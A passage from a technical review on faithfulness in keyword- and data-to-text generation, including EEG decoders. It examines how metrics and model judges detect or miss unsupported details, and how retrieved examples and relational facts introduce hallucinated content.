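The news texts with words deleted give some idea of how much higher the rate could be. Five keywords from a twenty-word sentence are a quarter of its words, so the closest row in the table of deletion rules is the 30% row. In that row, 15.8% of names were wrong after word-frequency deletion and 30.0% after surprisal deletion. At those rates, a sentence with three names, dates or similar details would contain at least one wrong detail between 40% and 66% of the time.

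This estimate could be too low. The remaining news text often included names and numbers, but Yang and colleagues' keyword list excludes them. Any name in a sentence written from those keywords would have to come from a triple, a retrieved example or the model itself. The estimate also leaves out correct guesses, even though the cues don't support them.

It could also be too high, because a sentence written from keywords doesn't need to contain any names. A model restoring a news article has to fill the gaps where the names were, but a model given the words "win, medal, later, serve, president" can write about an unnamed person.

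The requested length may also affect how often models add unsupported content. "A member of the rowing club won a medal and later served as president" has 14 words and adds very little to the keywords and the triple. It would meet the keywords-only prompt in *SYNAPSE*, which asks for 8 to 20 words. If a prompt asked for at least 20, the model would need six more words, and the cues contain no further information to fill them.

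## What the measures detect and what they miss

Checking sentences claim by claim is slow, so most studies also use automatic measures. Some compare the output with the source or a human-written reference sentence, and others compare it with the cues. If the model correctly guesses a detail that is missing from the cues, that detail should pass the first kind of measure and fail the second.

To apply both kinds to the rowing-club example, suppose the source is the first of these sentences:

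- Source: "She won a gold medal in 1956 and later served as president of the national bank."
- Output: "She won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as president of the rowing club."
- Cautious output: "A member of the rowing club won a medal and later served as president."

"She" and "gold" are then correct guesses. The year is wrong, and so is the organization, because she only belonged to the rowing club. The cautious output adds almost nothing to the cues.

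### Word overlap

BLEU compares runs of one, two, three and four words. For each length n, it takes the share p_n of the output's runs that also occur in the source, and then combines the four shares:

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

BLEU's first factor penalizes an output whose length c is less than the source's length r. In the example, the output shares 13 of its 16 words with the source and scores 67 out of 100, while the cautious output scores 30.

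ROUGE-1 also counts single words, while ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both sentences contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L gives the output 0.81 and the cautious output 0.53. Both measures score the sentence with two false claims higher because it has a metal, a year and an organization in the right places, and the words around them match even where the details are wrong.

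Real systems show a similar reversal. GAP, a small model that Wang and colleagues trained on WebNLG, scored 66.3 on BLEU, against 55.4 for their own best system. But when two model judges compared outputs in pairs, GAP ranked among the worst systems for both hallucinations and omissions.

Priyanka and colleagues found that the reference-based measures agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.92, but correlated only 0.06 to 0.36 with a model judge's faithfulness scores. Agreement among these measures is therefore weak evidence that any of them tracks faithfulness, although the judge misses some errors too.

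### Similarity in meaning

BERTScore gives partial credit for different words with similar meanings. A language model turns each word into a vector that also depends on the words around it. The program then pairs each of the n output words with the most similar source word and averages the similarities:

precision = (1/n) × Σ max similarity(output word, source word)

Pairing in the other direction gives recall, and the final score combines precision and recall. In the example, "1948" would probably pair with "1956" because both are years in nearly identical sentences. The wrong year is therefore likely to lower the score very little.

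Zou and colleagues compared this score with human judgments of their restored news texts. With 10% of the text kept, the restored texts scored about 0.84, but annotators found only 3% of the facts preserved. ROUGE-L for the same texts was 0.14, which at least reflected the loss of most of the wording.

BERTScore still ranked the 54 texts in the human study fairly well. Its rank correlation with the share of preserved facts was 0.776, where 1 would mean an identical order. But fluent news prose scores above 0.8 whatever its content, so 0.84 is near the bottom of the useful range. Even if 0.8 counted as zero, 0.84 would be only a fifth of the way to a perfect match.

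Choosing a system by its BERTScore can also mean choosing one that preserves fewer names. With half the text kept, the rule that Zou and colleagues designed to keep similarity scores high had a BERTScore of 0.948, compared with 0.931 for word-frequency deletion. But its restored texts contained 65% of the original names, compared with 72% for word-frequency deletion.

### Names and retrieval

Entity matching uses software to find names, dates and similar items in the output and the source, then compares the two sets. In the example, the software may recognize only the year, so it would catch "1948" and miss everything else. The version Mahapatra and Garain used focuses on people, places and organizations, so it would probably miss the year too.

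A name can also be preserved when the fact it belonged to is lost. With 10% of the text kept, the two deletion rules in Zou and colleagues' human study preserved 17% and 19% of the names across a larger set of articles, but annotators found 1% and 5% of the facts preserved. With half the text kept, both rules preserved 65% of the names, but annotators found 47% of the facts preserved under one rule and 58% under the other.

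Sentence retrieval, which Yang and colleagues used to score Brain-CLIPLM, is also a lenient test for longer texts. Zou and colleagues used summaries of 200 articles to search the restored texts. Even with the rule that preserved 1% of the facts, a word-matching search ranked the right article first 96% of the time. A few rare words are enough to identify an article, even if the rest of the restored text is wrong.

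### Coverage and PARENT

Coverage is the share of cues that appear in the output, so adding invented content never lowers it. The output in the example scores 100% and would still score 100% with ten more invented facts.

PARENT, which Dhingra and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses both the data and a reference text. Its developers wanted a fairer score for cases where the reference contains facts that the data lack. Leaving aside repeated words, its precision for runs of a given length is

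precision = average of [m + (1 − m) × w] over the output's runs

Here m is 1 if the reference contains the run and 0 otherwise. The weight w estimates how well the data support the run. In the simplest version, it is the share of the run's words that appear in the data. PARENT combines the precisions for runs of one to four words, as BLEU does.

Its recall has two parts:

recall = (recall of the reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall of the data)^λ

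The first part gives more weight to word sequences in the reference that the data support, so leaving out "national bank" lowers a system's score only slightly. The second part is the average share of each data entry that appears in the output. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each part counts.

With the source as the reference and the keywords and triple as the data, PARENT gives full credit to 15 of the output's 16 single words. "Gold" passes because it is in the source, and "rowing" and "club" because they are in the triple. Only "1948" fails. The cautious output gets about the same single-word score, so PARENT is fairer to it than BLEU is. But PARENT credits a detail found in either the reference or the data, so it can't distinguish a correct guess from supported content. It also misses the false link between the presidency and the club.

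### Entailment in both directions

Dušek and Kasner turned their two-way definition into a measure in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020). Their program uses templates to write the triples as simple sentences. To find additions, it uses an entailment model to estimate whether the output follows from all these sentences together. To find omissions, it uses the same model to estimate whether each triple's sentence follows from the output.

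In the example, the first test should fail because neither "gold" nor "1948" follows from the cues. It would fail even if every guess were correct. But the test gives one probability for the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which words caused the failure.

The choice of comparison text matters as much as the model. Mahapatra and Garain used SummaC-Conv, which measures entailment, and QAFactEval, which picks noun phrases from the output, writes questions that those phrases would answer, and checks whether another text gives the same answers. They generally compared outputs with the human reference rather than the data, so a correct guess could pass both measures. The same software would reject "gold" if it compared the output with the cues.

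| Measure | Compares output with | "gold" (correct guess) | "1948" (wrong guess) | "of the rowing club" (cues wrongly joined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, ROUGE | Source | Rewards | Penalizes | Penalizes |
| BERTScore | Source | Rewards | Penalizes slightly | Penalizes slightly |
| Entity matching | Source | Ignores | Penalizes if it checks dates | Usually ignores |
| Retrieval | Source | Rewards | Usually ignores | Usually ignores |
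| Coverage | Cues | Ignores | Ignores | Rewards |
| PARENT | Both | Rewards | Penalizes | Rewards |
| Entailment | Cues | Penalizes | Penalizes | Penalizes |

The last row shows what an entailment model should do, but actual models are less reliable. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, tested the method on human-labeled restaurant descriptions. The method detected 90% of the texts that annotators had marked as missing something, but only 33% of those they had marked as adding something. By the same labels, about 69% of its warnings about additions were false alarms.

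### Yes-or-no questions for a model judge

A language model can also judge the output by answering questions about it and the data. To measure faithfulness, Priyanka and colleagues asked their judges whether the data supported every fact, whether all names and values were correct, and whether any relation was reversed or contradicted. The faithfulness score is the share of these three questions that the output passes. For coverage, the judge decides for each triple whether the text describes it.

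In the example, a good judge would fail the output on the first question because of "gold" and "1948".

Priyanka and colleagues compared two judges with human annotations of 220 outputs, 110 from each of two systems.

| Fault | Found by people | Also found by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Also found by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, value or relation | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Output with an omitted triple | 12 | 11 | 10 |
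| Elaboration | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The judges agreed closely with people on omissions and often named the same missing triples, but they missed nearly all the elaborations. Their agreement on omissions may overstate their ability, because the researcher who settled the human labels could see the judges' explanations.

Similar totals can hide this failure. People found faults in 9 of the 110 outputs from Nemotron-3-Ultra, all of them elaborations, and DeepSeek flagged 6, but only one output was on both lists. DeepSeek and the people still agreed on 97 of the 110 outputs, because neither found a fault in 96 of them.

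### Why additions are hard to see

A judge can look for omissions by searching the text for each triple, and Priyanka and colleagues' coverage questions go through the triples one by one. The question about unsupported facts covers the whole text, so the judge has to work out which claims the text makes and then check whether anything in the data supports them. No cue conflicts with "gold", so nothing draws the judge's attention to it.

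The judge probably also shares the writer's language prior. If "gold medal" is a likely phrase for the writer, it is probably likely for a judge trained on similar text. If judges tend to miss probable additions, they will miss most of what the writer adds, because the writer tends to make probable additions. A judge from another company may not help much if both models were trained on similar text.

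GPTScore can miss unsupported content because it scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, given the data and an instruction. A natural-sounding addition may therefore lower the score only slightly or even raise it. Priyanka and colleagues found GPTScore's results inconclusive.

None of these studies tests the shared-prior explanation directly. A researcher could insert "gold" into some outputs and "platinum" into others, where the data include no metal, and compare how often the judge flags each word. If the explanation is right, the judge should flag "platinum" more often.

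### Where model raters agree with people

The model raters in Zou and colleagues' study did much better. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here, a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 judged whether each fact was preserved, distorted or missing. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the four annotators at 0.53 to 0.71, and GPT-5.6 at 0.54 to 0.59. The annotators agreed with one another about as well, at 0.40 to 0.59.

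This result is compatible with the missed elaborations. The raters had the original text and a list of three to five facts to look for, so their task resembled the coverage questions that Priyanka and colleagues' judges also answered well. The raters were also larger models than the two Flash judges, which ran with reasoning turned off. A stronger judge might find more elaborations, but the study doesn't test this.

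The evidence on inventions is weaker. The raters flagged about as many texts as people did, but Zou and colleagues don't report how many texts both groups flagged. The Nemotron example shows that similar counts can come from almost entirely different outputs.

Kappa becomes unstable when faults are rare. One of Wang and colleagues' raters found hallucinations in one of 50 outputs and the other in two. If the first rater's output was among the second's two, κ would be 0.66. If it was not, κ would be −0.03, although the raters would still agree on 47 of the 50. For rare faults, the number each rater found and the number they had in common are more informative than kappa.

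### Checkers that list the errors

A reader can't tell from a single score which words to remove. *OpeNLGauge* (2025) criticizes most measures based on language models for giving overall scores without precise explanations. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Data* (Martinez and colleagues, 2025) separates precision from recall, so that additions and omissions affect different scores, and reports moderate to strong correlations with human ratings of both. Its measure still doesn't identify individual errors.

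Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained models to label each fact as correct, incorrect, omitted or extra, and to calculate two scores from the counts:

precision = correct / (correct + extra + incorrect)

recall = correct / (correct + omitted + incorrect)

In one example, a text about Marie Curie mentions her move to Paris and her husband Pierre. Both details are true, but they lower the precision because the data don't contain them.

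The method would count the medal and the later presidency in the rowing-club output as correct. It would count "she", "gold", "1948" and the link between the presidency and the club as extra. If a president need not be a member, the output also omits the membership triple. Precision is then 2/6 (0.33) and recall is 2/3 (0.67). The cautious output scores 1 on both.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues created training examples by introducing errors into matching pairs of data and text. Deleting a triple from the data, for instance, leaves the text with an extra fact. The table gives results on these artificial errors in WebNLG. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right.

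| Checker | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 with a prompt | 81.7 | 78.1 | 18.0 |
| Best trained model for each error | 97.6 | 97.1 | 82.2 |

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that a checker can copy omitted and incorrect facts from the data but has to extract extra facts from the text. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. A checker's answer counts as correct only if its subject, relation and object exactly match the answer key, so "spouse" is marked wrong if the key has "husband". The trained models had an advantage because they had seen how WebNLG names its relations.

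The trained models detected artificial errors much better than errors that people had labeled in real outputs. On artificial errors in restaurant descriptions, they scored between 93.5 and 97.9 for extra facts. On real outputs with human labels for added content, none scored above 24.1. A prompted Gemma model with 27 billion parameters flagged 93% of the outputs with that label, but only 3.6% of its warnings were correct.

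The human labels may be part of the problem. The annotators barely agreed on what counted as added (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.104, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and no checker can match labels that inconsistent. In Mahapatra and Garain's study, three students reached 0.76 on the broader question of whether a text contained any incorrect or irrelevant fact. People may therefore find it easier to agree that a text has a fault than to agree on whether the fault is an addition.

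### The best agreement so far

*Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 measures with human ratings of 200 outputs, 100 from WebNLG and 100 from a new dataset that none of the measures could have been trained on. Three people rated each output from 1 to 3 for how correctly it represented the triples. The measures compared each output directly with the triples, so a correct guess could not score higher by matching a reference text.

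| Measure | Correlation on WebNLG | Correlation on new data |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.400 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.305 | 0.223 |
| BERTScore | 0.421 | 0.572 |
| BLEURT (trained to imitate human ratings) | 0.530 | 0.713 |
| Average of three model judges | 0.635 | 0.716 |

The highest correlation with human ratings on WebNLG was 0.635, from the three judges. On the new data it was 0.733, from BLEURT after a program had removed special characters from the triples. The best measures therefore account for about 40% and 54% of the variation in human ratings (the squares of the correlations). Removing the special characters lowered the three judges' correlation on WebNLG from 0.635 to 0.367. Huidrom and colleagues suspect that the judges had seen WebNLG in training and that the cleaning made it harder for them to recognize which texts belonged to which triples.

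Efimov-Zhang and colleagues report higher figures on another set of WebNLG outputs. The precision scores from their best checker had a rank correlation of 0.886 with human precision ratings, compared with 0.809 for GPT-5.1. But a larger model from the same family reached only 0.602, so the result depends heavily on which model they trained.

Neither study shows how well the measures detect elaborations specifically. Huidrom and colleagues' ratings combine additions, omissions and distortions in one number, and human precision ratings also fall when a fact is wrong. A measure that detected every reversed relation but missed every elaboration, such as "gold", could still correlate well with either set of ratings.

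### The smallest useful set

Three measurements are enough to cover additions, distortions, omissions and use of the input. None of them is BLEU or BERTScore.

| Measurement | What it detects | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim in the output with the cues | Additions and distortions | People, on a random sample |
| Look for each cue in the output | Omissions | A model judge, with some human checks |
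| Compare retrieval scores for real and random cues | Whether the output uses the input | Software |

The first measurement requires a written rule for tense, pronouns and rewordings, because annotators may otherwise disagree about what counts as an addition. A model can list the claims to help annotators find additions such as "gold", but people should decide whether the cues support each claim. If the source is available, they can then check the unsupported claims against it to separate correct guesses from wrong ones.

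The sample can be modest. If about 8% of outputs contain an addition, checking 300 of them would estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

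## Whether example sentences and relational facts help or mislead

Developers add retrieved examples to the keywords to show the model how people usually phrase such a sentence, and relational facts to give it something it may assert. In the rowing-club input, the example is "He won a gold medal in 1948 and later served as mayor", and nothing in it marks which parts are phrasing to borrow and which are details about somebody else.

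Those details are also likely continuations. Once the model has followed the example as far as "won a gold medal in", the phrase needs a year, and the input contains only one. Without the example, the model might never have started such a phrase.

A model given example sentences can write more fluently but also add more unsupported content. *What Makes Data-to-Text Generation Hard for Pretrained Language Models?* (2022) reports that GPT2-XL, an early model, often just copied its triples when it had no examples. With three worked examples, it wrote much more fluently but often added content that wasn't in the data. The comparison doesn't show whether that content came from the examples or from the model's training.

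### Copying from captions of other pictures

Research on image captioning has measured the copying directly. *Understanding Retrieval Robustness for Retrieval-Augmented Image Captioning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studied SmallCap, a small model that is given a picture together with captions retrieved from similar pictures. In one case, three of the four retrieved captions mentioned an elephant, and SmallCap's caption also mentioned one, which didn't match the picture.

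Li and colleagues ran a controlled test in which they gave SmallCap three captions and tracked the content words that at least two of them shared. When two captions were relevant and one wasn't, a shared word appeared in the output 86.47% of the time. This is mostly harmless, since a word that two relevant captions share usually describes the picture. When only one caption was relevant and the other two came from a randomly chosen picture, a shared word still appeared 20.84% of the time, even though the input picture and the relevant caption were about something else. Some of these cases may be coincidences, because the count includes common words such as "man", which could fit both pictures.

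SmallCap probably learned to copy words from the retrieved captions because copying nearly always worked in training. The table shows how often a word shared by most of the retrieved captions also appeared in the human captions and in SmallCap's captions.

| Captions retrieved | Human captions, training pictures | Human captions, new pictures | SmallCap's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.7% | 82.8% |
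| 3 | 97.5% | 86.5% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 91.0% | 96.7% |

Given three captions, SmallCap used a word they shared about 7 percentage points more often than the people who described the new pictures. It had learned to use shared words at a rate that suited its training pictures, but those words were less reliable for new ones. Some of the extra words may still be accurate, since people don't mention everything they see.

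Irrelevant examples can be worse than none. SmallCap scored 120.1 with the four best captions and 70.1 with four random ones on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions and gives more weight to distinctive words. In the worst case, random captions cut the score to about half of what the model achieved without retrieval. Training on a more varied mix of captions reduced the drop.

SmallCap is only one model, and a larger one may copy less. However, a captioning model can detect from the picture that there is no elephant, whereas no keyword in the rowing-club input conflicts with "1948". The results also suggest that retrieving several examples has mixed effects. If four out of five retrieved sentences mention a gold medal, the model should be more likely to write "gold" and less likely to copy a year that appears in only one of them.

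### Writing a sentence from three others

In some brain decoders, the language model receives only the retrieved sentences. Collautti, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs*, built such a system with EEG recordings of nine people reading film reviews and biographies. For each person, they used about 650 sentences for training and 50 for testing.

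A neural network turns the recording of a test sentence into a vector meant to represent the sentence's meaning. A search then finds the three training sentences whose recordings gave the most similar vectors. Llama-3-8B merges these three into one sentence, under instructions to keep their meaning and neither add nor remove information.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the outputs' average similarity in meaning to the true sentences was 0.181. As a control, Collautti and colleagues scrambled each recording in time and ran it through the same system, and the average fell to 0.139. The difference was statistically significant for the group, but for only four of the nine people individually. One person's real recordings scored slightly below the scrambled ones.

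Some of the gain may come from reading time. The system pads shorter recordings with zeros to make them all the same length, so the network could learn how long each sentence took to read. Scrambling removes this clue along with any information about language.

Collautti and colleagues excluded the test sentences from the search, which Brain-CLIPLM doesn't mention doing. This makes the score more trustworthy, but it also means that the three retrieved sentences at best share a topic or an opinion with the true sentence. Their names, places and events belong to other people and other films, and a language model that follows its instructions will preserve them.

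In one output that Collautti and colleagues present as successful, the person had read that Huxley was born in Godalming, Surrey, but the system wrote that "he" was born in Litchfield, went to school there and then studied medicine in Edinburgh. The similarity score was 0.551, three times the average, because both sentences are about an Englishman's birth. But the birthplace is wrong, and the sentence the person read doesn't mention education. These details probably came from the retrieved biographies. If so, Llama-3 followed its instructions, and the error came from treating those biographies as a description of Huxley.

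### Returning a sentence instead of writing one

A decoder can avoid invented wording by returning an existing sentence. Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Towards Linguistic Neural Representation Learning and Sentence Retrieval from Electroencephalogram Recordings* because they were concerned that language models write from memory regardless of what the EEG contains. Their system, ETER, has no language model in its final step.

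For each content word a person reads, ETER ranks 100 common words by how well they fit the EEG. The right word comes first only 8.7% of the time, but it is among the top 20 for 55.2% of the recordings, compared with about 19% for random guessing. ETER then tries combinations of the highest-ranked candidates, one per word read, and counts how many words from each combination appear in each sentence of the collection. It keeps the most promising combinations as it adds each new word, then returns the sentences that match best.

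The true sentence was in the collection, and ETER's success depended heavily on how many words it had to work with.

| Sentences tested | True sentence in the top five, at least 5 words | At least 7 words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Wikipedia biographies | 15.4% | 55.6% |

Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model, T5, to write the sentences from lists of keywords. One true sentence was about Adam receiving a single electoral vote in a presidential election. T5 wrote about a man taking Ritalin for hyperactivity. ETER returned a sentence with the right name and subject but a different event, Adam losing both the popular and the electoral vote.

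Returning an existing sentence therefore moves the error from the writing to the choice of sentence. A person wrote the sentence, and it may be true of what it originally described, but it can still be false of the source. A reader might find such an error especially hard to spot because its details are consistent with one another.

Returning a stored sentence makes the output easier to check. A system could show where the sentence came from, and a user could reject the whole sentence without searching it for an invented detail. In a communication aid, this method could work well for requests that a person makes every day, but it can't produce a sentence that nobody has stored.

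### Everyday knowledge as a cue

Work on the CommonGen benchmark shows why some relational facts act more like examples. Models in 2020 often combined everyday words in implausible ways, and researchers tried to correct this by adding two kinds of knowledge.

*KG-BART* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020) added relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to the language model BART. One set of relations connects the given words, such as fish and using a net. Another set supplies describing words. For "ski", "skier" and "mountain", the system ranks "snowy" above "small" or "flat" because "snowy" is closest in meaning to the three words together.

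KG-BART raised BLEU-4 from 26.3 to 30.9 and coverage from 97.35% to 98.68%. Three people rated 100 outputs from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average rose from 4.02 to 4.27. One of their criteria was whether the sentence used additional describing words, so an added word like "snowy" would have counted in a sentence's favor. Liu and colleagues did not measure unsupported content, which CommonGen doesn't penalize.

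ConceptNet's facts have the same form as the rowing-club triple, but they are general. The rowing-club triple describes one particular person, so a sentence about that person can repeat it. Mountains are often snowy, so "snowy" is a good guess, but the mountain in the source may not have had snow on it.

Fan, Gong and colleagues (2020), in *An Enhanced Knowledge Injection Model for Commonsense Generation*, used retrieved sentences instead. Given the keywords "front, guitar, microphone, sit", BART alone wrote about a guitar sitting in front of a microphone. When it also received a sentence about a singer performing for an audience, it wrote the more sensible "A singer sitting in front of the audiences while playing guitar." Fan and colleagues count "singer" as a missing concept that the retrieved sentence helpfully supplied. The new sentence also adds an audience, which was not among the keywords,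 and omits the microphone, which was.

The full system, EKI-BART, learns how much weight to give each retrieved word because irrelevant words in the retrieved sentence could "dominate the generation". In the paper's tests, BART alone scored 24.9 on BLEU-4, and the table shows the results with retrieval.

| Output | Sentences from caption collections and similar data | Sentences from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
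| Retrieved sentence, unchanged | 26.4 | 7.5 |
| BART with the retrieved sentence | 32.4 | 30.3 |
| EKI-BART | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The Wikipedia column is the best evidence here that examples improve phrasing, because the Wikipedia sentences raised BART's score by more than 5 points despite having little in common with the human-written answers. The other column is weaker evidence because an unchanged sentence from someone else's caption outscored BART, so a sentence can evidently score well by resembling the right kind of text.

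EKI-BART's weighting doesn't separate supported words from unsupported ones either. Training raises the weight of a retrieved word if it occurs in the human-written answer and lowers it otherwise. If most answers about medals included "gold", the system would learn to keep "gold" whether or not the keywords supported it.

Later systems developed the same idea. *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation* (2021) trains the search to choose more useful sentences. *KGR^4* (2021) adds steps that revise a draft. Its developers deliberately added misspellings and repetitions to some training sentences, but learning to fix these errors wouldn't teach a model to remove unsupported content such as an invented singer.

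### Examples chosen by their relations

When the input consists of complete facts, an example has less to add and may be safer. Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), in *Team SaarLST at the GEM'24 D2T Task*, report that choosing examples by what they call symbolic retrieval substantially reduces hallucination. Their search looks for training items that share the most relation names with the new input and have a similar number of triples, ignoring entity names and meanings. For a triple about where someone was born, it might find another person's birthplace and show the model how a writer expressed it. Such an example supplies patterns but no new facts about the subject.

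Such an example can also show where its details came from, because each training text has its own triples. If the rowing-club example came with a triple giving 1948 as the year of the win, the input would show that the year belonged to that person's data. But the example is a bare sentence, so the input doesn't show where the year came from.

Jobanputra and Demberg's system competed in a shared task whose inputs were true facts, facts with swapped names, and invented facts. Human raters scored each text from 1 to 7 on how well it kept to its input. *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports the official results. The table compares the system with the runner-up, DipInfo-UniTo, on avoiding additions.

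| Input | Symbolic retrieval | DipInfo-UniTo |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | 5.88 | 5.82 |
| Swapped names | 5.33 | 5.54 |
| Invented facts | 5.76 | 5.43 |
| All | 5.66 | 5.60 |

Only the difference on invented facts was statistically significant. That result is encouraging because a model can't rely on memorized facts about people and places that don't exist. But Jobanputra and Demberg's system used a larger language model than the other system, and Sedoc and colleagues found that systems with more resources usually ranked higher. Jobanputra and Demberg also don't report results for their system without the retrieved examples, so the claimed reduction has no baseline.

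The ratings may also reflect factors other than added content. On one set of true facts, human-written texts from WebNLG scored 5.05, lower than the retrieval system's 5.61. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward wording may lower people's ratings of accuracy. Another explanation is that the human writers did add more, which would fit He and colleagues' count of unsupported facts in WebNLG.

### Which missing facts get filled in

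Real inputs often lack a fact that the sentence seems to need. *SPOR* (2024) tested models on triples in which a placeholder replaced a name. In one test, the input described a mathematics journal founded in 1878 and abbreviated "Am. J. Math". The model supplied the hidden name, the American Journal of Mathematics, which the abbreviation nearly revealed.

Another input compared the Antares rocket with a rocket whose name was hidden, and gave a launch site for each. The model left out the unnamed rocket and assigned both launch sites to Antares. Hiding one name was enough to make the model assign a launch site to the wrong rocket, though it invented no new name or place. The error resembles "president of the rowing club", which joins an office to the wrong organization.

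The kind of relation also seems to affect whether a model makes up missing facts. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters about made-up people, companies and places, using 200 questions for each of 15 relations. When asked which country the made-up Tedoso Hall is in, one model answered "United States" when it should have declined to answer.

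They then measured how regular each relation is inside the model. A model represents a subject such as the Eiffel Tower as a vector **s**, and an object such as France as a vector **o**. For each relation, Lu and colleagues used real examples to fit one rule that predicts the object from the subject:

**ô** = W**s** + **b**

The matrix W and the vector **b** are the same for every subject. If the rule works well for examples that were not used to fit it, the relation is close to linear. The score is the average improvement in direction:

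Δcos = average of [cos(**ô**, **o**) − cos(**s**, **o**)]

Here cos is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the rule brings the subject's vector much closer to the right object. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94, while the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

All four models invented answers more often for the more linear relations, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. For two larger models, with 24 and 123 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.58. Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear rule produces a plausible object even when the model has no information about the subject. For example, the rule would map an unfamiliar landmark to some country. No simple rule maps a company to a chief executive's name, so the model would be more likely to decline to answer.

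When the models gave wrong answers about real subjects, the answers were also more plausible for more linear relations. They were more often of the right type, such as an actual company for the maker of a product (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For less linear relations, the models more often made up a person who doesn't exist. Readers may therefore be least likely to notice unsupported content where models add it most readily.

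The evidence is correlational and covers only 15 relations. There are far fewer countries than possible chief executives, so differences in the number of likely answers could explain part of the pattern. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped predict invention after they controlled for simple measures of these differences, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They also told the models to answer with a short phrase, which may have discouraged refusals.

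With a keyword prompt, by contrast, the model isn't asked for the missing object and can write a sentence without it. If the pattern carries over, the model should be more likely to add a nationality to a sentence about the rowing-club member than to add the name of a coach. Researchers could test this by removing one triple at a time and counting how often the model puts back each kind of fact.

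### When an added cue is evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to decide what an added cue is worth. For two candidate sentences, A and B:

new odds = old odds × P(new cue | A) / P(new cue | B)

Both probabilities are also conditional on the cues already known. A cue narrows the choice when it is more likely to appear with one source sentence than with another. A triple recording that the person won a silver medal would be very unlikely if the source said "gold", so it would nearly rule that source out.

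An example retrieved using only the keywords gives no evidence about whether the original sentence contained "gold" or "silver", because both versions would retrieve the same example.

The example may still improve the model's general expectations if the collection resembles the source. For instance, a collection full of gold medals is some reason to expect another. But one sentence should only slightly change the model's estimate of a year. If 32 years are equally likely, each has a probability of about 3%. Counting each year once and adding the example as one more observation raises the probability of 1948, the example's year, to 2/33, or about 6%. A model that copies the year would therefore be wrong about 94% of the time.

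A search that uses the brain signal may draw on information that no keyword captures, so the sentences it retrieves are evidence for whatever the search can detect. In Collautti and colleagues' system, retrieving three biographies would be some evidence that the person was reading a biography, but not that the text mentioned Litchfield.

| Added cue | Effect on the choice of sentence | What the output may assert from it |
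|---|---|---|
| Fact about the same person or event | Narrows it | The fact |
| General fact, such as mountains being snowy | Shifts the guess | Nothing about this case |
| Example found with the keywords | Shifts the guess | Nothing |
| Example found with the brain signal | May narrow the topic | The topic, if tests show the search detects it |
| Stored sentence that could be the source itself | May settle it | The whole sentence, once the user confirms it |

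A fact can also be safe to assert without being part of the source. If a database supplied the year the rowing club was founded, the model could add it and remain faithful to its evidence. This might improve an encyclopedia entry, but it would make a person using a communication aid mention a date she never had in mind. For decoders and communication aids, facts are therefore most useful when they supply a detail that the keywords imply but don't specify. For example, the keyword "president" implies that the person led something. A triple naming the national bank would specify what, but examples about other presidents would not, however many there were.

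## Methods that reduce unsupported content, and what they cost

Better cues leave fewer gaps, but a few keywords and a triple will nearly always leave some. Developers can intervene while the model generates text, during its training or after it has written a draft. They can also replace the model with fixed rules, or let the speaker decide what the sentence should be. A stricter prompt is the lightest remedy, but it works only if the model follows it. Stronger remedies sacrifice more coverage or fluency, or take more effort.

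### Forcing the keywords in

Constrained decoding leaves the model as it is and changes how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. To make sure that all the keywords appear, the program uses this rule:

P(next word | text so far, all keywords appear) ∝ P(next word | text so far) × P(all keywords appear | text so far, next word)

The first factor on the right is the model's ordinary prediction, and the second is the probability that the required keyword will appear in the text. Suppose the keyword is "president", the text so far is "She won a medal and later served as", and the model gives "captain" a probability of 0.5 and "president" 0.3. If "captain" comes next, "president" might have a one-in-ten chance of appearing later. If "president" comes next, the second factor is 1 because the keyword has already appeared. The products are 0.05 for "captain" and 0.3 for "president",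 so "president" becomes six times as likely as "captain".

Looking ahead is difficult because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with their length. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model of text for which a program can add up the probabilities of all continuations exactly. Its method, LTLA, also gives the hidden Markov model the language model's internal representation of the text so far. On CommonGen, LTLA included every keyword in every sentence, while an older method, FUDGE, did so only 47% of the time. LTLA also scored 32.1 on BLEU-4, compared with 29.0 for a standard hidden Markov model. In a separate test on avoiding toxic language, LTLA made decoding 14% slower.

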